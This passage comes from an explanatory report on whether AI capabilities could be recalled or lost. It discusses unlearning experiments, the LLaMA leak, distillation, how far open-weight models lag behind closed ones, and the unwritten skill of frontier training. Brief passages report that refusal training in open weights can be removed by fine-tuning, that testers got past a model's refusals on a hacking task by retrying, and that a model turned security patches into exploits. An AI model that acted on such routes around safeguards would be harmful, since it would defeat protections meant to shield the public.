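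If the preprint explanation is right, the second team stopped because it had read the answer, and it might otherwise have finished a few months later. The low count would then be weak evidence of how replaceable the ideas are. Merton made this argument about discoveries credited to only one person, and fast communication makes it more plausible in AI than in most fields.

### Making a model forget and then reinvent

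In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find an algorithm again after their knowledge of it was suppressed, an experiment nobody can run on a community of scientists. They chose 20 classic algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network and Strassen's method for multiplying matrices quickly. They used further training, known as unlearning, to suppress one algorithm at a time in three small open-weight models. The training rewarded a model for giving a readable answer that revealed nothing about the algorithm.

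Afterwards, the models answered between 90 and 96 per cent of test questions without revealing the suppressed algorithm. Zhao and colleagues then set programming problems that required that algorithm. The models could run code, submit solutions and get feedback on their failures. A solution counted only if it passed all the tests within a time limit meant to rule out slow methods. Each model had 128 attempts at each algorithm without hints, and the test was repeated with two levels of hint.

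| Help given | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B | At least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| A general hint about the approach | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| A step-by-step description in words | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Without hints, no model recovered the other nine algorithms, which included Strassen's and were mostly among the harder ones. The problem itself could indicate that a fast method existed by stating how fast a solution had to be. For example, one problem asked the model to invent a shortest-route algorithm and gave the speed it should reach. This knowledge was often not enough, but models recovered five of the nine with a general hint and the other four with a step-by-step description. Even a partial record of an idea may therefore make recovering it much faster.

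The experiment is only a loose model of real forgetting. Unlearning may leave traces of an algorithm in the weights, which would make the algorithm easier to recover. It can also damage other abilities. Gemma's average score on a mathematics test fell from 82 to 68 per cent, so some failures may be due to a weaker model as well as a missing idea. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had failed to produce Strassen's algorithm without hints even before the unlearning.

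The size of the models matters more. The three models had between 4 and 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems have. Zhao and colleagues did not try unlearning on larger models. They stopped two models with 27 and 31 billion weights from writing the algorithms' names, but this was a much milder test because the knowledge was still in the weights. Those models still solved problems for all 20 algorithms, though less often than before.

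Zhao and colleagues cite two earlier Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), which used language models to find algorithms better than the best human-designed ones on selected tasks. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method, which the small models could not recover without hints, needs 49.

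So the nine failures show the limits of small models, and probably not of AI in general. The new algorithms aren't direct evidence of rediscovery either, since the systems' language models had learned from the existing literature. In practice, a surviving frontier model would contain the basic ideas of machine learning, so people could ask it for them.

### How long might it take?

Suppose that every paper, program and trained model vanished, along with everyone's memory of the methods, but the chips and data survived. People would still know that a machine trained on a large amount of text could hold a conversation and write programs. They would also have millions of chips built to multiply matrices, a strong clue to what the lost methods did. Several people found backpropagation with far less encouragement, so its rediscovery might take a few years at most.

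The later ideas would also have to be rediscovered, and some depend on earlier ones. It originally took eight years to get from Krizhevsky's image network in 2012 to GPT-3 in 2020, the first language model to show a wide range of abilities from text alone. Researchers then had weaker chips and did not know where their work would lead. A few years to a decade is therefore a reasonable guess for recovering the main ideas, though no experiment supports a precise figure. Laboratories usually reproduce a rival's success in much less time, but they already know nearly all the methods when they start.

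If people no longer knew that advanced AI was possible, rediscovery could take much longer. Few would spend large sums on training networks without a reason to think it would work. At Clancy's rate for ordinary ideas, 2 to 3 per cent a year, each idea would take between 23 and 34 years to have an even chance of being rediscovered. But it is hard to imagine this knowledge being lost, because so many people have used AI systems and would remember what they could do.

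If the chips were lost, researchers could still work out much of the mathematics on paper, as Linnainmaa and Werbos did, but they would need new chips to find out what happens when a network becomes very large. The 26 years between the 1986 paper on backpropagation and the 2012 image network give some idea of how long it can take to get the hardware and data a sound method needs. Losing the data would probably matter less, because people could collect it again as long as they still had books and websites.

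Merton's condition also applies to all of these estimates, because they depend on how many people are looking. If ten groups each had a 2 per cent chance a year of finding a lost idea, there would be an even chance that at least one had found it within about three and a half years. If a ban left only one group at work, it would take about 34 years to reach an even chance.

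## Can published code, data and model weights be recalled?

Code, training data and weights are the three layers of AI capability that consist of files. People who lose a file only have to find one surviving copy, whereas they would have to rediscover a lost idea. Once strangers have downloaded a file, its publisher cannot take it back and usually cannot find out who has it.

### What a download contains

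In early November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A month later *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it the most capable open-weight model. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, is on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It offers the 2.8 trillion weights as labelled tables of numbers, along with a licence and some custom code for the model's arithmetic. It also gives two commands, one to install vLLM, a free program that runs language models, and another to start the model.

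The size of the files depends on how precisely they record each weight. They take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes a weight, or 1.4 terabytes at half a byte, a common way to save space with a small loss of accuracy. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gave both figures and concluded that the consumer graphics cards in a single machine could not realistically run the model. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, has the same number of weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of its files as 1.56 terabytes. Files of that size fit on one ordinary hard drive and take about three and a half hours to download at a gigabit a second.

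Running the model costs far more than storing it. It uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, but these keep changing, so a fast system has to hold the whole model in memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough room and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. An ordinary computer could instead read the weights from its disk as needed. At half a byte each, 104 billion weights take up 52 gigabytes, so a drive that reads five gigabytes a second would need about ten seconds for each fragment, or more than twenty minutes for a hundred words. That is too slow for most purposes, but a cheap drive can preserve the model until its owner can get better hardware.

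Smaller models are much easier to run. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI lists its 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies, but a torrent has no central copy to remove. Within another week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released a program that ran the smallest model on a laptop.

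Meta released LLaMA's successor for anyone to download that July, and by March 2025 the company had counted a billion downloads of the Llama family. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, so there are fewer copies than downloads. But if only one download in a thousand produced a lasting copy, there would still be a million copies. More than three years after the leak, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gave students a link to a copy of the largest original LLaMA model, posted by an account called "huggyllama" rather than by Meta.

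Even when developers withdraw a model quickly, copies can remain in circulation. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it almost at once because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already copied the weights and soon put them back online. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several companies had used as training data, also remained available by torrent after a Danish anti-piracy group got a website to take it down in 2023.

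A government could do more than Meta did by making it a crime to have the files and ordering Hugging Face and the cloud computing companies to delete them. Most businesses would then stop using the models, and newcomers would find them harder to get. But the order would not reach private drives or countries that had not joined the ban. Software that searched for known files would also miss any that their owners had encrypted or slightly retrained. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, concludes that once weights are public, their developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, control access or withdraw the model.

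### What the owner of a copy can do

A copied model stays as capable as it was when it was released. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards, since AISI finds that people with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers did not need to fine-tune one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task, because they got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

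Someone with a copy of a model does not have most of what the developer used to make it. Moonshot published a technical report and some of its infrastructure code with Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. But Moonshot kept the training data, so Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* concludes that nobody could reproduce the model from scratch with what was released. This is normal for open releases. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable ones, and none included the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A few research groups do publish weights, data and code together, and Lambert lists Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM among their models. All of these are far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

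Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that people with an open-weight model can use it but not improve on it. That is roughly true of most of them, but Chinese developers have recently made large improvements without training a new model from scratch. 问舟 reports that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further on tasks from hundreds of fields. Z.ai, another Chinese company, wrote that its GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anyone could have downloaded K3 or GLM-5.2, but few groups have the many chips, graded tasks and skilled people needed for the further training. People with suitable chips will therefore be able to do at least what the published models can do, and some groups may be able to do more.

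### Copying abilities without copying weights

Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities to another model even if the developer never publishes the weights. Someone sends the first model many questions and saves its answers, often including the reasoning. They then train the second model to produce the same answers. The second model can usually handle language well before this training, so distillation only needs to add to its abilities.

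DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did this in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It used R1's answers to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on three tests. AIME is a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, MATH is a broader and easier set of contest problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

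| Model | Weights used for each fragment of text | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion weights, so even the largest student is about a twentieth of R1's size on disk, yet that student lost only 3 to 9 points. The smallest student still solved most of the MATH problems, but barely a third as many AIME problems as R1. Its GPQA score is worse than it looks, because guessing among the four options would earn 25 per cent. Small students therefore keep the easier skills and lose much of the knowledge and the harder reasoning. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than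 its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

Distillation needs surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to distil R1. MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of training on its models' outputs, may have collected 100 billion. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks distillation is becoming less important because models now gain many of their abilities by practising tasks instead of imitating another model.

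If a company deleted a model that the public had been using, other models already trained on its answers would keep the abilities they gained, and anyone who had saved those answers could train more such models. The company could prevent this only by never letting outsiders use the model, or by limiting access to customers it trusts.

### How far behind are the published models?

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, shows how much ability can no longer be recalled. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a recent estimate of this lag for cybersecurity in *The Epoch Brief*.

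| Source | Date | What the models were compared on | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | The length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cybersecurity benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
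| Raschka | December 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 93 days |

Part of the difference depends on which day the count ends. Raschka counts from the release of the first publicly available closed model that reached an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December. The cybersecurity estimate works in a similar way. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162). Those two models came out six to seven months before the October comparison, but only about four to five months before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August.

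The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. Open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind in 2026 on benchmarks with secret questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers of open models may be training them, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. The secret tests may exaggerate the gap a little, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect the questions, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Lambert also suspects that public indexes overstate open models' performance, and expects the best of them to stay six to nine months behind.

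All these comparisons leave out models that companies use internally but have not released, so the lag behind the strongest existing models is probably longer.

If every closed model vanished tomorrow, people with enough chips would still have roughly the abilities available to the public three to ten months ago. That lag measures how old the remaining abilities are, not how long it would take to rebuild the lost models.

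### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten notes that Anthropic did not sign but said it supports open weights for models without dangerous capabilities. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

Supporters of open releases value them partly because they are permanent. A hospital or a small country that builds on a downloaded model need not worry that the developer will change it, raise the price or switch it off. Supporters also argue that criminals will get hold of such models whatever the law says, so defenders should have them too. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, makes this case in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. His company used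 an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach.

The other side argues for caution before a release because it is permanent. AISI acknowledges the benefits but warns that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates an irreversible risk of misuse. It sees the lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses with the best closed models before similar abilities are available without safeguards. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that Delangue's argument is overstated because a hospital cannot adapt in a week, as attackers can.

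Astral Codex Ten takes a position between the two and favors waiting. It expects the first serious incidents to be limited and governments to respond with a ban. That ban would stop new releases but leave earlier ones in circulation, so waiting is safe only if the models already public by then could not cause a much larger disaster. The essay acknowledges a version of this risk for biological weapons, because attacks are so rare that AI might improve a lot between attempts.

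Z.ai tried a more gradual approach with GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at hacking as the leading American models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. At this stage, a developer can still decide not to publish the weights. After publication, it can control their use only through the licence, and Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of the terms in these licences. A licence may deter a large company with something to lose from a lawsuit, but it doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

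### Could a company erase its own models?

The most capable models are closed, and only their developers and the cloud companies that host them have the weights. A company could in principle erase such a model by deleting the working copies in every data centre, the backups, and the intermediate versions saved during training. If it had encrypted all of these, it could destroy the keys instead.

A company that wanted to erase its model could feasibly delete its own copies, but outsiders would find this hard to verify, because a dishonest company or one disloyal employee could keep the whole model on a few drives. Even the company could not be sure that nobody had stolen a copy before the deletion.

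Governments have already ordered the deletion of AI models on a small scale. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had developed from its customers' pictures. Everalbum had not published the models, so the commission had to order only one company to delete them.

Leading AI companies are keeping the weights of retired models rather than deleting them. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of old models for research and the possibility that models have interests of their own. The promise does not cover what would happen to the weights if the company failed. When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from its chat service in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would keep the weights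 on a special hard drive for future historians. These promises make accidental loss less likely, but anyone trying to halt AI for good would also have to deal with a growing archive of retired models.

### How files disappear on their own

Files can also be lost by accident. Hard drives often fail within a decade, so someone has to keep moving the data to new ones. In September 2025 a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, more than 500 times the size of Kimi K3. The files had no outside backup. A similar fire could destroy a closed model that its owner keeps at one site, but not a popular open-weight model, which has copies in many places.

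Training data is more vulnerable to loss than model weights. The Pew Research Center found that 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Some well-known datasets are only lists of links. LAION-5B, which many developers used to train image models, linked to 5.85 billion pictures, so it shrinks whenever a website hosting some of them closes.

Archives preserve some of what the live web loses. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has been saving web pages since 2008 and offers them through Amazon's cloud. In 2024 Hugging Face published FineWeb, a cleaned selection of this text. It contains about 15 trillion tokens and takes up 44 terabytes, which a university could easily store. So the general text that language models are first trained on would probably survive the loss of any one archive. The data for later training is easier to lose. AI companies pay experts to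 write examples and graded tasks and keep the results secret, so this data could disappear if a few companies did.

Code takes up little space, and programmers copy it constantly. In 2020 the code-sharing site GitHub stored 21 terabytes of public programs on film in a former coal mine in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. The snapshot included the main free tools for building neural networks, but it predates nearly all the code for today's language models.

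Old code may not work on new computers, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on its own custom code, on vLLM and on software for particular chips, all of which change every few months. A programmer who understood the design could write a replacement. In 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a program that runs Llama 2 models in about 700 lines of C, a language in use since the 1970s. Newer designs are more complicated, and a fast program for thousands of users is much harder to write than a slow one for a single user. But the weights would become unreadable only if nobody still knew how such models work and no written description of the design survived.

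A preserved model's knowledge also becomes dated, because it stops at the end of training. A model from 2026 will have no information about the laws or software of 2040 unless somebody supplies the documents, but its mathematical ability will not decline. Current models can already use recent material supplied to them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

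## How much of building a frontier model is unwritten skill?

Suppose a new team had the published papers, working training code and enough chips. What would it still lack? MacKenzie and Spinardi asked the same question about a country in a similar position that wanted to build a bomb. People who train AI models also say they rely on unwritten skill. John Schulman led post-training at OpenAI, the later stage that turns a model that only predicts text into a useful assistant, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2024. He said post-training took many skilled people and "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge", so a newcomer could not set it up immediately, though distillation could make up much of the difference.

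Companies rarely describe this skill in detail. One exception is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which explains how the company trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, in about a month on 384 Nvidia H100 chips. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, a lecture on the same kind of work, Lewis Tunstall says that most of the decisions that mattered never appear in the final paper.

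### Where training depends on judgment

A team has to choose the text it trains a model on, and sensible choices often turn out badly. Scientific papers, for example, can make a small model worse because their style is so narrow. Published advice does not always work for other models. One research paper recommended making a quarter of the text computer code. When Hugging Face tried this, its test models got worse at English, so it cut the share to a tenth. Automatic methods for choosing the proportions did no better than careful trial and error.

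The team settles most of these questions with small experiments, changing one thing at a time. Hugging Face ran more than 100 of them for SmolLM3. Experiments and debugging took 161,280 chip-hours, more than half as much as the main run's 276,480. The team could still test only a fraction of the possible combinations, so it had to judge which experiments were worth running. It also had to judge which results to trust, because a change that helps in a short test may not help in a long run. Some researchers gamble on a "yolo run", a large run with many untested changes. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* calls managing these runs well a coveted skill.

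Once the main run starts, engineers watch the loss, a measure of the model's error, which should fall smoothly. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff on training the model of that name, released in 2025. They said that about half the time, something that looked really bad turned out to be fine. Stopping for every alarm would waste a lot of expensive computing, but ignoring a real fault could ruin the model.

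SmolLM3 had the opposite problem, because its loss looked fine while something was wrong. About a trillion tokens into a planned 11 trillion, the model was doing worse on tests than an older, smaller one had at the same point. The engineers had split the model between pairs of chips, and both chips in each pair had started from the same random numbers instead of different ones. They found the error within a day and restarted the run. They noticed it only because they had kept the older model's results, which a new team would not have had. They also recognised another fault in the order in which the model read its data, because they had seen a similar one a few years before.

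Hardware faults can be just as hard to recognise. During the training of GPT-4.5, a program crashed once every hundred or thousand steps, and OpenAI's engineers said the crashes would have been easy to dismiss. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* traces such trouble to a rare bug in a standard function for adding numbers, which gave wrong results without any warning. OpenAI has built tools to help its staff tell broken chips from mistakes in the code.

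Software can replace some of the unwritten skill. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model on about a thousand chips, hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times.

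Post-training depends heavily on what Hugging Face calls taste. Its engineers once trained an earlier model on a dataset that looked excellent on paper, and the model answered "How are you?" with equations. While chatting with a version of SmolLM3, they found that a bug had deleted every system message, the instructions that tell an assistant how to behave, from the training data. They had not seen this in the test scores. Leading laboratories get surprises too. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported that when OpenAI turned its o3 model into a chat version, most of the model's published gains disappeared.

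Much of this knowledge is what Collins calls relational, meaning that people could write it down, and Hugging Face did so in its playbook. A new team can now read that paired chips need different random numbers. Deciding which experiment to run next, or whether to stop a run, is closer to the weapons designers' judgment. Hugging Face thinks people learn this by doing it, and that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

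### How long rivals took to catch up

Outsiders who knew only the outline of a method have often reproduced its result quickly. If unwritten skill were a large barrier, this would have taken them years.

In late 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any other. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The academics knew the general design from what DeepMind had made public, but not the exact structure of the network or how DeepMind had trained it. From the published charts, Epoch AI estimated that RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 about 90 on a measure of how well the predicted shapes matched the real ones. RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

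DeepMind published its full method on the same day the academics published theirs. It did not release its training code, so another academic group, OpenFold, wrote its own and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy by late 2022. In this case, a thorough written description seems to have given outsiders most of what they lacked.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1, but several laboratories had their own versions within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at about a tenth of o1's, though its figure for o1 is speculative. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement.

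Knowing that it could be done probably helped. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory succeeds, others see that they can too and put their people and chips to work on it. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, Okemwa quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who called knowing that something is possible "a huge cheat code". The history of o1 fits this. Buck Shlegeris writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI had kept the work secret for about ten months. No rival released such a model in that time, but rumours had circulated since November 2023, and some rivals may already have been working on the same idea.

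All these laboratories had relevant experience. DeepSeek had trained large language models before, and the protein researchers had spent years on the problem. Their speed is therefore better evidence of how long an experienced team needs for the next step than of how long a beginner would need.

Two attempts to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, were closer to starting from scratch. EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, published a model about a ninth as large in February 2022. Hugging Face organised dozens of contributors to build BLOOM, which was as large as GPT-3. They spent a year preparing the software and data, and released the model in July 2022. So people with little experience of training at that scale took about two years, including time spent finding enough chips.

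### What copying cannot make up for

Epoch AI doubts that a lab can overcome a tenfold shortage of compute by copying its rivals. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), face a shortage of roughly that size. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the two combined.

Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still have to train its own model. If that took three months, the rival would have moved further ahead by then. In practice the company would also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still have to do that work despite what they learn from others. Copying also helps the leaders, who read their rivals' papers and hire their researchers.

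Epoch AI cites an economics study which found that when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. That is a real benefit, but it does not suggest that copying could replace most of a research budget. The Chinese companies do not depend only on copying, either. In testimony to the US Senate, Helen Toner (2026) described their scientists and engineers as "genuinely innovative".

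Most of this argument is about catching up with a leader who keeps improving. A group trying to recover a lost capability would have a fixed target, but it would still need to pay for the experiments and the final training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and says that independent researchers cannot afford to replicate one, so outsiders have had little chance to find out which skills matter only at the largest scale.

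### Companies that had the chips

Some companies with plenty of chips and talented staff have still struggled. Interconnects names Google, which went through reorganisations and muddled launches before its training teams worked well, and Meta, whose long gaps between models suggested that its teams were not there yet. Meta announced a very large model called Llama 4 Behemoth in 2025, and Epoch AI cites reports that the company discussed abandoning it. Epoch AI also thinks that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably weaker than they should have been given their training compute. The Information reported that OpenAI dropped a model called Arrakis in 2023 because it ran less efficiently than expected.

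Interconnects blames organisation more than missing technical knowledge. Many groups contribute data, tests and methods to a single model, and someone has to decide what goes into it. Managers may insist on an idea that the experiments do not support, or try to include everyone's work. Avoiding these mistakes takes what Sims called transactional knowledge, and the leading laboratories keep their team structures secret.

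As with Iraq's bomb programme, it is hard to tell whether lack of skill or bad management caused the difficulties at Google, Meta and xAI. But all three companies produced capable models, while Iraq never built a bomb. The companies' difficulties look like the friction that MacKenzie and Spinardi described.

### Secret methods and published recipes

Leading laboratories publish much less than they once did. OpenAI gave GPT-3's size and design in 2020 but withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, Schneider and Hauser (2024) asked what a government would gain by stealing GPT-4's weights and reading OpenAI's emails for a few months. Their guest Shawn Wang replied that the government would still lack the "hard-won expertise" needed to manage large groups of chips. He said some of that expertise was specific to the data centre Microsoft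 had built for OpenAI.

Shlegeris, who works on AI safety outside the AI companies, thinks they have fewer important secrets than people suppose, since open-weight models are not far behind. He estimates that inside access would be about as useful to him as seeing two and a half months into the future. But he was considering information that is useful for safety research, which is different from the skill of training a model. He also talks to company staff all the time, so he already hears much of what they know.

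Secret methods do not stay in one company for long. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and are often simple enough to pass on. Wang said much of this sharing happens at parties in San Francisco. Researchers also change employers so often that Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading laboratories as a single, tightly connected ecosystem. If one laboratory closed, most of its methods would probably survive in the others.

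Security measures that protect AI know-how from theft also make it easier to lose, as the Byzantines lost Greek fire. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up information so that fewer people know a whole method. Lawsuits may also make it riskier to take knowledge to a new job. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* gives the example of xAI, which accused OpenAI of poaching its staff.

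Meanwhile, other groups are writing down more of the craft. Before the SmolLM3 playbook, Hugging Face published a free manual on spreading training over many chips, based on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. Epoch AI notes that OLMo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Chinese companies publish long technical reports, which Nathan Lambert has used to describe the post-training of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 stage by stage.

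Good documentation can save a lot of work. The Allen Institute spent about four months in 2024 developing Tülu 3, a recipe for post-training, and evaluated about 1,000 versions of its models. Interconnects estimates that a few engineers could now apply the recipe, and that developing new methods takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

But the fullest records describe much smaller models than those at the frontier. If the leading laboratories all closed at once and their staff scattered, the published recipes would preserve most of the general craft, though the details of the largest training runs would be much more likely to be lost.

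### The falling price of GPT-2

GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019, shows how much cheaper remaking something can become. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy trained a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on an average of 22 tests. Willison (2026) quotes his figures for both models.

| | OpenAI, 2019 | Karpathy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 Google TPU v3 | 8 Nvidia H100 |
| Training time | 168 hours | 3.04 hours |
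| Price of one chip for an hour | $8 | About $3 |
| Total cost | About $43,000 | About $73 |

The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Faster chips and lower rents explain part of the fall, and better methods and data explain the rest. The effect of methods and data is clearer in later training times. nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*, which tracks attempts to beat Karpathy's time, shows 2.76 hours a week later. By mid-March the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot. Contributors had nearly halved the training time in about six weeks, and anyone can download the improved training program.

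If the cost of matching today's frontier models fell at the same rate, a model that cost $500 million to build could be matched for about $5 million five years later. That would require people to keep improving chips and methods. A halt to AI work would slow the fall in cost but would not undo the savings already made and recorded.

The $73 also leaves out the cost of learning how to do it, since Karpathy could draw on seven years of other people's experiments. And a model this size needs only one machine, so the figure is a poor guide to how hard it is to keep thousands of chips working together for months.

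### Faster practice than bomb designers had

Someone relearning how to train models would get far more practice than a new nuclear weapons designer. The United States conducted just over a thousand nuclear tests in 47 years. In one recent project, Prime Intellect had AI agents do about 10,000 small training runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours in total. Each run averaged less than an hour and a half on one chip, which costs a few dollars at ordinary rental prices. Most of the Tülu 3 experiments finished in under a day.

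The results are also easier to interpret than those of a nuclear test, because an engineer can stop a training run, examine any number in the model, and repeat the run with one thing changed. Hugging Face found the error in its random numbers by training a smaller model with and without the suspect part of the program.

The largest training runs are more like nuclear tests, because they are expensive and a laboratory can afford only a few. Some faults appear only in these runs. One of the programs that fed data to SmolLM3 worked in every short experiment but slowed down badly when the engineers set it up for the full run. OpenAI did several very large trial runs before GPT-4.5 to reduce the risk of such faults.

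A capable team with the papers, the code and enough chips, but no experience of frontier training, might therefore need a year or two to relearn most of the craft. BLOOM and EleutherAI's model took about that long when far less had been published, though today's frontier models are much more complicated. Experienced people would shorten the work. Anthropic's founders, who had come from OpenAI, took less than a year to set up large-scale training at their new company.

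## How many people can build frontier AI, and how fast would that number fall?

A new team might need a year or two to learn frontier training. Experienced people could shorten that time, but only if enough of them were still around. Nobody keeps a register of these people, so estimates have to come from staff numbers, author lists, conference records and surveys, which all measure different things.

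### Four groups of people

*Users* can get useful work out of a finished model. *Model trainers* can train a model, even if only a small one on a single graphics card. *Frontier staff* have worked on training a frontier model. *Leaders* can direct such training, which includes choosing the design and data and deciding when to stop. Each group falls mostly within the one before it, though a technician who keeps the chips running on a frontier project may never have trained a model.

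Users are the easiest group to count. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Engineering* page put the number of ChatGPT users at more than 1 billion. That figure covers only one company's product and includes people who ask it only simple questions.

The most careful figure for model trainers covers only the United States. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, used employee profiles to estimate that about 519,000 people there had jobs designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying AI systems in March 2026. Earlier counts were higher because they included people who only use AI tools in other jobs. CSET's figure still overstates how many people can train models, since someone can deploy a model without knowing how to train one.

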